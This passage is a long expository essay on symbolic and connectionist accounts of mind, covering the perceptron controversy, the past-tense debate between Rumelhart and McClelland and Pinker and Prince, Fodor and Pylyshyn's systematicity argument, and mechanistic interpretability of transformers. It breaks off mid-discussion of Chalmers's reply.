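# Symbolic and connectionist accounts of mechanisms, and whether a hybrid account can reconcile them

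## Rule systems, neural networks and mechanisms

Cognitive science and artificial intelligence have two main accounts of how a thinking system works. On the symbolic account, thinking means applying rules to symbols, roughly as a student of algebra rewrites one equation as another. On the connectionist account, it means passing activity through a network of simple units joined by links whose strengths are learned. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have disputed which account fits the human mind since the 1980s, and the dispute now extends to the large neural networks behind current AI systems. Engineers can read every number inside such a network but cannot tell from the numbers alone how it arrives at an answer. Some researchers look for rules and symbols inside these networks. Others think those concepts misdescribe the networks, and a third group wants a hybrid account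 that draws on both.

### Symbol systems

The best-known definition of a symbol system comes from *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a lecture by two founders of artificial intelligence (Newell and Simon, 1975). The lecture describes a machine that holds physical patterns called symbols. Occurrences of symbols, called tokens, are physically related to one another, for example by lying side by side, and so form larger structures called expressions. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions.

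A few lines of logic show such a system at work. Suppose that the machine has two rules. From any expression of the form A & B ("A and B"), it may write A. From A together with A → B ("if A, then B"), it may write B. It starts with the first two lines below and adds the others:

1. P & Q (given)
2. P → R (given)
3. P (from line 1, by the first rule)
4. R (from lines 2 and 3, by the second rule)

If P means "it is raining", Q means "it is cold" and R means "the match is off", this is a small piece of sensible reasoning. The machine can reach line 4 without using these meanings, just by checking that the pattern on line 3 has the same shape as the pattern to the left of the arrow on line 2. The rules therefore respond to form, and they still apply if (S & T) replaces P throughout, because A and B can stand for any expression, however complex.

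Newell and Simon traced this idea to the logicians of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, who made progress by treating logic as a game played with meaningless tokens. Their own definition restores meaning by tying it to what the machine can do. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the machine can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Some expressions designate processes, which the machine can carry out, as a computer does when it runs a stored program.

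They used this definition to hypothesise that a large enough symbol system can be organised to act with general intelligence, and that anything that acts with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a symbol system. They presented this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Its wording leaves open whether a neural network that behaves intelligently would refute the hypothesis or would itself prove, on analysis, to be a symbol system.

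### Connectionist networks

A connectionist network has no obvious store of expressions. Although it is hostile to connectionism, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) describes such a network fairly. The network consists of many simple units. Each unit adds up the activity arriving along its input lines and changes its own state according to the sum, usually by comparing the sum with a threshold. Each link has a weight, which scales the activity that passes along it, and these weights are the network's only memory.

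Take a unit with three inputs, whose current values are 1, 0.5 and 1, and whose weights are 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4. The weighted sum is

(1 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.5) + (1 × −0.4) = 0.65.

If the threshold is 0.5, the unit switches on. Learning changes the weights. If the unit should have stayed off, a training procedure might lower the first weight from 0.8 to 0.6. The sum then falls to 0.45, so the unit stays off the next time this input arrives. Training a network means repeating such small corrections over many examples until the outputs are right. In most networks, a pattern of activity over many units codes each item, and each unit helps to code many items. Researchers call this distributed representation.

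A unit might have two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with both weights set at 1 and a threshold of 1.5. The sum can be 0, 1 or 2, and only 2 passes the threshold, so the unit comes on exactly when both inputs are on. One can correctly describe it as a device that adds and compares or as a device that computes the logical "and". Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that connectionists accept a more general point, that with enough threshold units one can build a machine that does everything a conventional computer does. So a device can fit both definitions, as a network when one looks at its units and as a symbol system when one looks at what larger groups of units do. Nobody can tell from the definitions alone whether brains or trained networks are like that.

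### Mechanisms and levels of analysis

Both camps are trying to find what philosophers of science call a mechanism, which consists of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce the behaviour that someone wants to explain. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI) sets out the main versions of the idea. Stuart Glennan's, from 1996, stresses parts that interact according to causal laws, while Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver speak of entities and activities. All of them give organisation a central place, because parts such as a clock's wheels and springs cannot tell the time when they are loose in a box.

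To find a mechanism, researchers break a behaviour down into sub-tasks, then look for the parts that perform each one. Sometimes they check their account by rebuilding the whole from what they have learned. Rabiza's example is a study in which Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI examined units that respond to curves in an image-recognition network. They traced the connections backwards, layer by layer, and found that early units detect simple oriented patterns, later units combine these into lines, and still later units combine the lines into curves. Then they wrote the procedure they had inferred into a new network from scratch.

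The parts of a mechanism can themselves be mechanisms. A curve detector, for example, is part of the mechanism that recognises a dog, and it has smaller parts of its own. Rabiza notes that explanations stop at whatever parts researchers in a given discipline consider unproblematic, so a biologist need not describe quarks. The same device can therefore have more than one description, depending on where researchers stop and which groupings they treat as parts along the way.

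David Marr, who studied vision, proposed a different division that cognitive scientists have used ever since. His three levels of analysis are three questions about one system: what problem it solves, what procedure and representations it uses, and what physical form it takes. An abacus and a pocket calculator can both add, but they use different procedures and materials. The abacus has beads that stand for decimal digits, while the calculator usually works in binary. Marr's levels are easy to confuse with the nesting of mechanisms. His questions are all about the same whole, whereas going from a curve detector to one of its units means going from a whole to a part.

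One possible reconciliation places symbols at Marr's middle level and networks at the bottom. Fodor and Pylyshyn favoured a version of this, in which networks describe the neural structures that implement a symbol system. Connectionists who offer networks as an account of thought itself reject it. In 1988 the computer scientist Goel and two colleagues argued that the camps offer rival representations and procedures for the same tasks, and that the harder work is at the top level, in saying what the task is and how it divides into subtasks. Goel reports the connectionist reply that hardware constrains procedures, so a machine made of many parallel units may solve a task in a way that no one would think of by starting from the top, and he accepts this point. Fodor and Pylyshyn based their own view on defining a level as cognitive if its states represent something about the world, and both camps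 make claims about that level. Showing that neurons form a network would therefore leave open whether the mind, described in terms of what it represents, is a network too.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the trained networks in later sections are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that large language models use. A large language model takes in text and predicts how it continues. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (Newell and Simon use "token" more broadly, for any occurrence of a symbol.) For each token the model looks up a vector, a list that can contain thousands of numbers. One can picture the vector as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

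The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from about a dozen in small models to a hundred or more in large ones. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block of ordinary units, much like the one worked through above, which processes each position separately. At each position, an attention head scores that position and every earlier one for relevance, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and combines information from those positions in proportion to their shares. In "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a head working at "cabinet" might give "keys" a share of 0.9 and so bring forward the information that the subject is plural, which the model needs to predict "are" rather than "is".

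Both components add their output to the vector they read instead of overwriting it. If the vector at some position is (2, 0, 1) and a head contributes (0, 3, 0), later layers receive (2, 3, 1). The activity vector at each position is therefore a running sum of everything the layers have contributed so far, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Any division of labour inside a transformer is learned in training, not programmed, so researchers have to look for it.

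### How the two camps formed and changed places

*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), which draws on publications and interviews with those involved, traces both traditions to the cybernetics movement of the 1940s, which studied brains and machines together. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed how neuron-like elements could carry out formal logic. Marvin Minsky, later the most famous critic of neural networks, built a network machine with Dean Edmonds in the 1950s. By the end of that decade the two traditions had separated. Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell built the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify patterns, and two groups at Stanford built similar devices. Symbolic researchers wrote programs for digital computers and modelled the mind on the computer, while Rosenblatt wanted to model a machine on the brain.

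In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could not do. The best-known example is "exclusive or", where a unit should come on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t, and let the unit come on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds t. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so t cannot be below 0. It must come on for either input alone, so a and b must each exceed t. But then a + b exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also comes on when both inputs are on. A single unit therefore cannot compute "exclusive or" with any choice of weights. Adding a layer solves the problem. One unit computes "or", another computes "and", and a third comes on when the first is on and the second is off. Researchers at the time lacked an accepted method for training the extra layer.

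The proofs about single-layer machines did not condemn neural networks in general, though most of the field thought they did. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) gives a largely social explanation, arguing that the official reading of the proofs resulted from the establishment of symbolic AI as a legitimate field with its own funding and authority. Symbolic AI was on the rise, its centres at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford controlled access to computing resources, and digital machines were displacing the analogue hardware that the early networks used. Papert conceded part of this argument in 1988, when he wrote that AI had appropriated *Perceptrons* as proof that neural nets were "universally bad".

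The 1991 thesis goes further and argues that technical superiority is the outcome of such a controversy and so can never be its cause. This seems too strong, because the limits of single-layer networks have been proved mathematically, and by Olazaran's own account interest returned when methods for training several layers arrived. But extending those limits to all networks was a judgement, and the circumstances he describes help explain why so few people contested it.

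During the 1970s the remaining network researchers worked mostly at the edges of psychology and neuroscience, more of them in Europe than before. Symbolic AI succeeded commercially in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that draw inferences from a store of specialist knowledge, but it did less well at recognising speech and images and at common-sense reasoning. A group that called its approach parallel distributed processing took advantage of these weaknesses. In 1986 three of its associates, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, made back-propagation widely known. The method works backwards from the output error to find how much each weight in each layer contributed to it, then corrects the weights accordingly. The group's *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes appeared in the same year. Goel remembers the excitement and the claims that symbolic AI had failed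 and that networks could already do everything it did, or soon would.

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks could not explain why people who can think one thought can also think others made of the same parts, unless the networks implemented a symbol system. The same year, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticized in detail a network from the 1986 volumes that had learned the past tenses of English verbs. Engineers kept developing networks despite both critiques. After 2010, with far more data and computing power, networks with many layers came to dominate image recognition and translation, and the approach became widely known as "deep learning".

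Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, tried to measure these reversals. They gathered 106,278 publications that used connectionist terms such as "perceptron" or "deep learning" and 65,522 that used symbolic ones such as "expert system" or "theorem prover", and followed the ratio of cited works in the two collections over time. Because the method tracks vocabulary, its results depend on the search terms. For instance, "minimax", a way of searching through moves in a game, counts as symbolic whatever its user believed about minds. A second analysis relies less on labels chosen beforehand. The researchers took 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence, picked out the 100 most-cited authors, and linked those cited together in the same papers. A community-detection algorithm split these authors into two cohesive clusters, so the division between the camps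 appears in whom people cite as well as in what they say about each other. Cardon and colleagues also find it ironic that neural networks, which symbolic researchers had long mocked, now succeed under the name those researchers had used for their own work, "artificial intelligence".

### Which parts an explanation should name

The success of neural networks settled which technology to build, but not how to explain it. Connectionists and symbolic researchers can still disagree about what the same network contains. Goel illustrates this with an image-recognition network. A connectionist sees a system that learned from data with no prior knowledge, while a symbolic researcher sees knowledge in the network's layout, in the choice of inputs, and sometimes in internal units that stand for abstract concepts.

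The philosophers Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by working out which of its parts matter and how their activities fit together. The network's design is a poor guide to these parts, because training creates functional parts that no one specified. Some are circuits, which are groups of connected units that perform a function together. Others are subspaces, which are sets of directions in the space of activity and would not appear in a wiring diagram.

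Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches images with text. When someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Pointing out that the label influenced the answer does not explain why the network relied on it. Researchers who looked inside found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. One could describe such a unit as a symbol for the thing, since it responds to the thing in whatever form it appears, or equally as a weighted sum that two kinds of input can push over a threshold. Kästner and Crook hold that which parts count as relevant depends partly on what the person asking wants to know. Even so, some descriptions will better predict what a network does next and what happens when someone tampers with it. Should an explanation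 of a trained network then describe its parts and operations in terms of symbols and rules, vectors and weights, or some combination of the two?

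## What it means for a mechanism to follow a rule

People who say that a mechanism follows a rule may mean one of three things. They may mean only that its behaviour fits the rule, so that anyone who knows the rule can predict what the mechanism will do. They may mean that it stores the rule and consults it, as a cook consults a recipe. Or they may mean that the rule is built into it, so that its parts carry out the steps of the rule although none of them contains a statement of it.

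A planet's orbit fits Newton's law of gravitation, but the planet contains no stored copy of the law, and no part of it measures the distance to the sun while another part squares the result. A pocket calculator does have parts that carry out the steps of a rule. When it adds 27 and 15, one part of its circuitry adds the last digits and passes a carry to the part that adds the next ones. Each step of the carrying method taught at school matches a piece of the circuit, even though the circuit reads no instructions. If the connection for the carry were cut, the calculator would answer 32, which is the answer the rule gives without its carrying step. Many calculators compute square roots by reading stored instructions one at a time, so a single device can have one rule built into its circuitry and another stored as instructions.

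A child who says "goed" is a harder case. Adults say "went", so the child is probably not repeating something heard. The word fits the rule "add -ed to form the past tense", and the child may have that rule stored unconsciously or built in. Or the child may have no such rule and may say "goed" under the influence of similar words such as "showed" and "rowed". In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko taught children invented verbs such as "rick" and found that they tended to say "ricked" for the past. Many researchers took this as proof that children know a rule. The dispute over the English past tense was largely about whether that inference is sound.

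### A network that learned the past tense

Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), tried to produce the same behaviour without storing a rule. They compared language to a honeycomb. A rule describes the honeycomb's regular cells, but the pattern comes from the forces that balls of wax exert on each other under pressure, and the wax contains no rule. They also wanted to reproduce how children learn. At first, children use a few common past tenses correctly, including irregular ones such as "came" and "went". Then they learn many regular verbs and start to say "comed" and "goed". These errors fade over several years, while the ability to inflect new verbs remains.

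The network receives the sound of a verb's base form and produces the sound of its past tense. It has 460 input units and 460 output units, with a link from every input unit to every output unit.

A set of active units has no order, so units for single sounds could not distinguish "pit" from "tip". Rumelhart and McClelland therefore split each word into overlapping triples, each made of a sound and its two neighbours. If # marks the edge of a word, "came" becomes #-k-ay, k-ay-m and ay-m-#. A unit for every possible triple would have required more than two billion links, and learning about one triple would not have carried over to similar ones. So each unit stands instead for a triple of broader sound features. For example, the unit for "interrupted consonant, vowel, interrupted consonant" comes on for both k-ay-m and p-i-t. Each triple of sounds activates 16 such units. To spread learning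 further, Rumelhart and McClelland also switched on most of the units that differ from these 16 in one neighbour's feature.

Unlike a simple threshold unit, an output unit here comes on with a probability that depends on its weighted sum:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T))

Here net is the weighted sum, θ is the unit's threshold, and T controls how random the response is. A sum equal to the threshold gives a probability of one half, and a much larger sum gives a probability close to 1. Training corrects the weights and thresholds in steps of 1 whenever a unit's state differs from the state the correct past tense requires.

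A toy version with eight input and eight output units shows how this can lead to errors like "goed". Every input pattern consists of one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular output keeps the first two units and changes 7 to 8 or 8 to 7, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. The one exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on the exception and a single regular pattern, and after 20 rounds it got both mostly right. Then they trained it on all 18 possible patterns. Because all the patterns share one set of weights, ten rounds of training on the 17 regular patterns along with the exception shifted the weights so far that the network turned 1-4-7 into 1-4-8. After 500 rounds, the links from units 1 and 4 had changed enough to keep 1-4-7 the same, and nearly every answer was correct.

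The full model went through the same sequence with real verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, presenting each ten times. They then added 410 more, of which 334 were regular, and trained it on all 420 verbs 190 times. Performance on the common irregular verbs dropped as soon as the new verbs came in. When the researchers compared the network's output with a short list of candidate forms, errors such as "gived" and "gaved" were together stronger than "gave" for about 20 rounds. Then the correct forms recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Some finer details also matched children's speech. For example, the network, like preschoolers, tended to leave verbs ending in t or d unchanged in the past tense, as with "hit".

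Rumelhart and McClelland also tested the network on 86 verbs it had not been trained on. It got over 90 per cent of the sound features right. In a stricter test, they let it choose among a much wider range of sound strings and counted any string above a set strength as a response. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs among them, the correct past tense was the only response. For 12 more, it appeared alongside a wrong one. The network also produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", though alongside "weeped" and "clinged". Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that one can explain how children learn the past tense without treating a rule as "anything more than a description of the language".

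### Pinker and Prince's objections

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince criticized the model part by part. Many of their objections concern design choices that another network need not share.

Coding words as triples loses some distinctions. In Oykangand, an Australian language, *albal* means "straight" and *albalbal* means "ramrod straight", but both words break into exactly the same set of triples. "Silt" and "slit" have no triples in common, although they sound alike. With this code, the network can also learn to reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it can learn to copy it, though no known language forms words by reversal.

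The training list is a more serious problem, because it produced the dip in performance. Regular verbs jumped from 20 to 80 per cent of the list just when the errors began. Rumelhart and McClelland defended this by arguing that children's vocabularies grow very quickly and that the later verbs are mostly regular. Pinker and Prince checked transcripts of children's speech and found that regular verbs made up roughly half of each child's verbs throughout, with no consistent rise before the errors started. This finding greatly weakens the model as an account of how children learn verbs, since the dip was its most striking success.

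Pinker and Prince also disputed the source of errors such as "ated". The network produces them by blending "ate" with "eated". But children also say "wenting", which suggests that they sometimes mistake an irregular past for a base form and then inflect it normally. In an experiment by the psychologist Stan Kuczaj, errors like "ated" almost disappeared when the test sentence supplied the correct base form. Pinker and Prince also sketched a simple learner that gives each candidate rule a strength and lets the rules compete, and argued that it would explain several of the model's other matches with children's speech equally well.

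The two sides scored the test on new verbs differently. Pinker and Prince counted any wrong or missing response as a failure, and by that measure the network failed on 24 of the 72 regular verbs. It gave no response for "jump" or "soak", and it gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that the young children in Berko's study supplied the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51 per cent of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that such experiments underestimate children, and that in any case children become adults who have no trouble with "soaked".

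Critics also complained that the model treats the past tense in isolation. The ending -ed has three pronunciations, as in "walked", "jogged" and "patted", depending on the last sound of the verb. The pronunciation of -s varies in nearly the same way, in plurals ("hawks", "dogs", "hoses"), possessives and verbs. A grammar can state this adjustment once and apply it to every ending, whereas a separate network for each ending would have to learn it anew.

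The broadest objections apply to any network that represents a word only as a set of active features and maps it directly to an output. Such a network cannot distinguish words that sound the same. The past tense of "ring" is "rang", but the past tense of "wring" is "wrung", and an army that surrounds a city has "ringed" it. A baseball player who hits a catchable fly ball has "flied out", because this verb comes from the noun "fly". Adding units for meaning would separate these words, but Pinker and Prince thought this was the wrong solution, because "hit", "strike" and "slap" are close in meaning and form their past tenses in three different ways. Speakers need to register which word they are using and whether it comes from a noun.

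The network also has no variable to stand for "the stem, whatever it is". The regular rule adds an ending to any stem, whereas the network links endings to particular sound features, so a verb with an unfamiliar mixture of features may not get one. Pinker and Prince suspected that this was why the network produced no past tense for "jump" and "pump". Many languages also form words by doubling a stem, roughly like "boom-boom", and a network without variables can learn this only for the kinds of stem in its training. Finally, the model computes several past tenses at once and does not record which features belong to which, which is how it produced "slept" as the past of "slip".

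Pinker and Prince allowed that a network with more layers might avoid these faults by developing internal counterparts of stems and endings, but said that it could then turn out to be a rule system made of units. In a later letter, they denied ever having claimed that such networks could not learn the rule in principle, and said they cared about which theory is true of people. In the same exchange, Prince and Pinker (1988) argued that connectionists could either keep to simple networks, which make interesting predictions, or move to networks that can compute anything, which explain nothing until someone says what rules they implement. But even a network that could compute almost anything in principle will make particular mistakes after training on particular verbs, and researchers can compare those mistakes with people's.

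Pinker and Prince allowed that a rule can be built into a network without being stored there. If each input unit has a weight of 1 to its counterpart in the output and 0 to every other output unit, the network carries out the rule "copy the word", though no part of it reads that rule. The honeycomb argument counts against stored rules but not against built-in ones. To decide whether a network has a rule built in or merely fits one, they proposed asking why it has its structure. If the structure makes sense only in light of the rule, the rule belongs in the explanation. By this test, the 1986 model had some linguistic theory built in. Its designers blurred the neighbours in each triple but never the central sound, for reasons that came from the study of speech sounds and not from any property of networks. The test is harder to apply to learned connections, because no designer chose them.

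### A rule for "walked" and a memory for "went"

Pinker and Prince proposed an alternative, known as the dual-route account, which Pinker and others later developed. A rule adds -ed to any verb, and a memory stores the irregular past tenses. Retrieving "went" from memory blocks the rule. A child says "goed" when the rule is available but the memory of "went" is still too weak to block it. The memory is associative, meaning that similar words support one another, so verbs tend to stay irregular if they are common or belong to a family such as "blow", "grow" and "throw". The account's explanation of irregular verbs is therefore close to a connectionist one, but it explains regular verbs by a rule instead.

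If people form regular past tenses by rule and retrieve irregular ones from associative memory, resemblance to known verbs should matter for irregular endings but not for regular ones. Sandeep Prasada and Steven Pinker tested this with invented verbs in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns* (1993). People readily accepted "splung" as the past of "spling", which resembles "spring" and "cling", but not "nust" as the past of "nist". They accepted -ed as easily on the odd-sounding "ploamph" as on the ordinary-sounding "plip". In Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network, however, resemblance to known verbs strongly affected regular endings as well. This is good evidence against that network, but it does not show that every single-mechanism model would fail in the same way.

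In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002), McClelland and Patterson systematically criticised the dual-route account by testing three of its predictions. It predicts that children acquire the regular ending suddenly, that the ending applies uniformly whatever a verb sounds like or means, and that brain damage can disrupt the rule while sparing the memory. A connectionist account predicts the opposite in each case, and they argued that the evidence favours it on all three. The slow disappearance of children's errors is weaker evidence than it may seem, since a child could acquire the rule suddenly while memory for the exceptions improved over years. Half-regular verbs are a bigger problem for a strict division between rule and memory. "Kept", "felt" and "said" change their vowels but end in t or d, as regular past tenses do. Rumelhart and McClelland's network handled such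 verbs relatively easily for that reason, whereas a memory that stores each past tense whole gives the shared ending no special role.

Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won. They thought the model's core ideas had nevertheless spread through the study of language, where researchers now pay much more attention to statistical patterns.

### Inflection in later networks

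In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell returned to the problem with an encoder-decoder, a network that reads a word one sound at a time and then writes out another word. It needs no triples, and they reported that it overcame most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms. A year later Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater trained the same kind of network repeatedly from different random starting weights. How closely it matched people's treatment of invented verbs varied from run to run, and even the combined results matched people less well than an older rule-based model did.

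Newer networks can also learn a pattern without extending it as people do. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) examines Spanish verbs such as *poner* ("to put"), which has an unexpected g in *pongo* ("I put") and throughout the present subjunctive (*ponga*, *pongas*). The researchers trained transformers to produce a third form of a verb from two others, and compared them with 107 Spanish speakers who had done the same with 15 invented verbs in an earlier experiment. The transformers learned the pattern in real verbs, but none extended it to the invented ones as the speakers did.

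The amount of training text may also matter more than the difficulty of the grammar. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested language models on the plurals of 30 invented words in each of four languages: Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The size of a language's community predicted accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did. A system that depends on examples could still be following rules, because working out rules from examples also requires enough examples.

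A network can also learn a regularity that differs from the grammar-book rule. *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (2025) examined networks trained on recorded speech, using analogies such as "daughter is to daughters as lip is to lips". The relation between singular and plural nouns carried over to verbs ("own", "owns") and even to "beside" and "besides", where the s marks neither a plural nor a verb form. Assuming that these networks follow the English plural rule would therefore lead to wrong predictions about their behavior.

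The past-tense dispute showed that Berko's inference was too quick. A network with no stored rule inflected new verbs and made errors like "goed", so neither behaviour proves that a child has stored one. The dispute did not settle whether children, or larger networks, have the rule built in. Answering that requires changing something inside the system, as with the calculator's carry. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) describes a test of this kind for the choice between "a" and "an". The researchers found that the relevant information about a word's sound lies along a single direction in the vectors that a language model looks up for its tokens. A model might contain this information without using it, so they invented tokens whose vectors differ only along that direction. If the model's choice of article follows that difference,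 memory for familiar phrases cannot explain the choice, because the model has never seen the tokens.

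## The argument from systematicity

In the same 1988 volume of *Cognition* as Pinker and Prince's critique of a single network, Fodor and Pylyshyn published a much broader attack on connectionism. They argued from a general fact about thought, so their argument, if it works, applies to any network offered as a rival to symbol systems.

They begin by comparing two ways of knowing a language. A tourist with a phrase book could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, yet have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because one can learn any line of a phrase book without the others. Native speakers are never like this. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity. They hold that thought has it too, since nobody can think that John loves the girl while being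 unable to think that the girl loves John. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic: a mind able to think some thoughts can also think those made of the same parts rearranged.
2. This is not an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Symbol systems explain it, because in them the representations of related thoughts share constituents, which are parts that contribute to the meaning of the whole and can recur in other wholes.
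4. Networks do not explain it unless they implement symbol systems.
5. The mind is therefore a symbol system, and a network can at most describe how the brain implements it.

An older argument for constituents assumed that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could reject that assumption, since no one ever understands more than a finite number. The argument from systematicity does not need this idealisation, because systematicity appears even in sentences of three or four words.

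Suppose English has a rule that a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, in that order, make a sentence. Since "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, a rule that allows "John loves the girl" also allows "the girl loves John". Shared constituents also explain patterns of inference. A rule that detaches the first part of "P and Q" also works on "P and Q and R", so a mind that can make the longer inference should also be able to make the shorter one. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with a simple network in which a unit labelled "A & B" excites a unit labelled "A". Although the first label contains the second, the first unit does not contain the second unit. The labels are there for the reader, and the network would run the same way without them.

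In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) presents the challenge to connectionism as a dilemma: if it cannot explain systematicity, it is inadequate, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a symbol system, it is not an alternative to symbol systems.

### A language of four sentences

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, use a small example to show why a network must do more than behave systematically to meet the challenge. In their example, a population of minds has a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. Here a could mean "Ann", b "Bill" and R "sees". A network might store these sentences as a list of four separate items with no parts in common, which is probably the most efficient method for such a small language.

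Minds with this list would pass every behavioural test of systematicity, but the list does not explain why they all have all four sentences. Without bRa, the remaining three items would make an equally good list. On the symbolic analysis, a sentence is any name followed by R followed by any name, so two names give 2 × 2 = 4 sentences. Removing bRa alone would require a more complicated rule, and removing b would also remove aRb and bRb.

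Phillips (2007), in the review *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments*, compares this inference to asking dozens of people how much money they are carrying. If every amount is a multiple of five cents, the smallest coin is probably worth five cents. The pattern in the amounts is evidence about the coins that make them up, and Fodor and Pylyshyn treat the pattern in people's abilities the same way.

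### How systematic people are

Some critics deny that the pattern is this neat. The philosopher Kent Johnson argued in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* (2004) that natural languages are not systematic in the usual sense, which requires that words of the same kind can replace one another in any sentence. "Put" and "stow" are verbs with similar meanings, yet one can say "John stowed his gear" but not "John put his gear", and "John put his gear down" but not "John stowed his gear down". Similarly, one can say "show Martha the book" but not "describe Martha the book", and "the men each read the book" but not "the men every read the book".

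A defender of systematicity could sort words into finer kinds, so that "put" and "stow" no longer count as the same kind of verb. But if words belong to one kind only when they can replace one another everywhere, then systematicity is true by definition and there is nothing left to explain. Johnson also holds that the systematicity of thought faces similar problems.

These examples limit the premise more than they refute it. They concern which strings of words are grammatical, and a person who cannot say "John put his gear" may still be able to think the thought it would express. They also do not affect Fodor and Pylyshyn's central cases, since no one has produced an English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" but not "The girl loves John." Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that it is uncertain how systematic natural languages are. They mentioned idioms as exceptions: knowing "kicked"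 and "bucket" does not help someone understand that a man who kicked the bucket has died. Their argument requires only that there be a large amount of systematicity to explain.

They extended the premise to animals, with less support. If animal minds were unsystematic, they argued, we would often find animals that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but never the one with the triangle larger than the square. They were "prepared to bet" that such animals are rare, apart from special cases such as an animal's response to the shape of a predator. That is a reasonable guess, but they cited no experiments to support it.

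### Symbol systems with gaps

Kenneth Aizawa accepted that thought is systematic and asked whether symbol systems explain that systematicity. In *Explaining Systematicity* (1997), he concluded that Fodor and Pylyshyn had set a standard so high that their own theory fails to meet it.

Aizawa's model of a good explanation comes from astronomy. Seen from the Earth, planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre could account for this by making each planet travel on a small circle whose own centre travelled round the Earth, but their only reason for adding the small circles was that the observations required them. With the Sun at the centre, the apparent backward motion follows from the Earth and the other planets all going round it. As Phillips explains, Aizawa held that connectionists also add an assumption only to fit the observations. Some networks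 are systematic and some are not, so connectionists have to assume that the mind is one of the systematic ones. Aizawa then pointed out that some symbol systems are unsystematic too.

It is easy to build a symbol system that is not systematic. If we replace the four-sentence language's rule, "any name, then R, then any name", with "a, then R, then b", the new rule still combines symbols according to their form, but it produces only aRb. To explain why a mind is systematic, the symbolic theorist must therefore assume that it has the right rules, not just that it is a symbol system.

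Robert Hadley noticed the same symmetry but drew the opposite conclusion, that both theories explain systematicity once each has its extra assumption. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, replied that an arbitrary assumption does not explain the right result, even if it guarantees it.

Goodale and Mascarenhas defend the symbolic side by claiming only that symbol systems are systematic by default. To block some combinations, a designer has to divide the names into classes and say which class may go where, which complicates the grammar. A network has no such tendency towards completeness. This seems a fair reply to Aizawa, but it weakens the original argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted systematicity to follow from the basic design of the mind, whereas a default is a matter of degree, and some network designs may have it to some extent. A transformer, for instance, looks up the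 same vector for "John" wherever the name occurs in a sentence. Experiments are needed to find out whether that is enough to make it treat John alike in every position.

### What the argument would rule out

David Chalmers objected to the claim about networks in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990) and in a revised version, *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993). Fodor and Pylyshyn show that a network with one unit for each concept cannot represent structured thoughts, and add that the same is true if each concept is a pattern over many units. These two cases cover every possible network, so the argument would also rule out networks that implement symbol systems. But everyone agrees that such networks are possible and can represent structured thoughts, so the argument must contain a mistake.

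Chalmers compares Fodor and Pylyshyn to a scientist who claims to prove that life could not have arisen on any planet. When someone mentions the Earth, the scientist replies that the proof applies to every other planet. But if the proof contains no premise about the Earth, the scientist cannot simply exempt it afterwards, and any change to the proof that would exempt the Earth might exempt other planets too.

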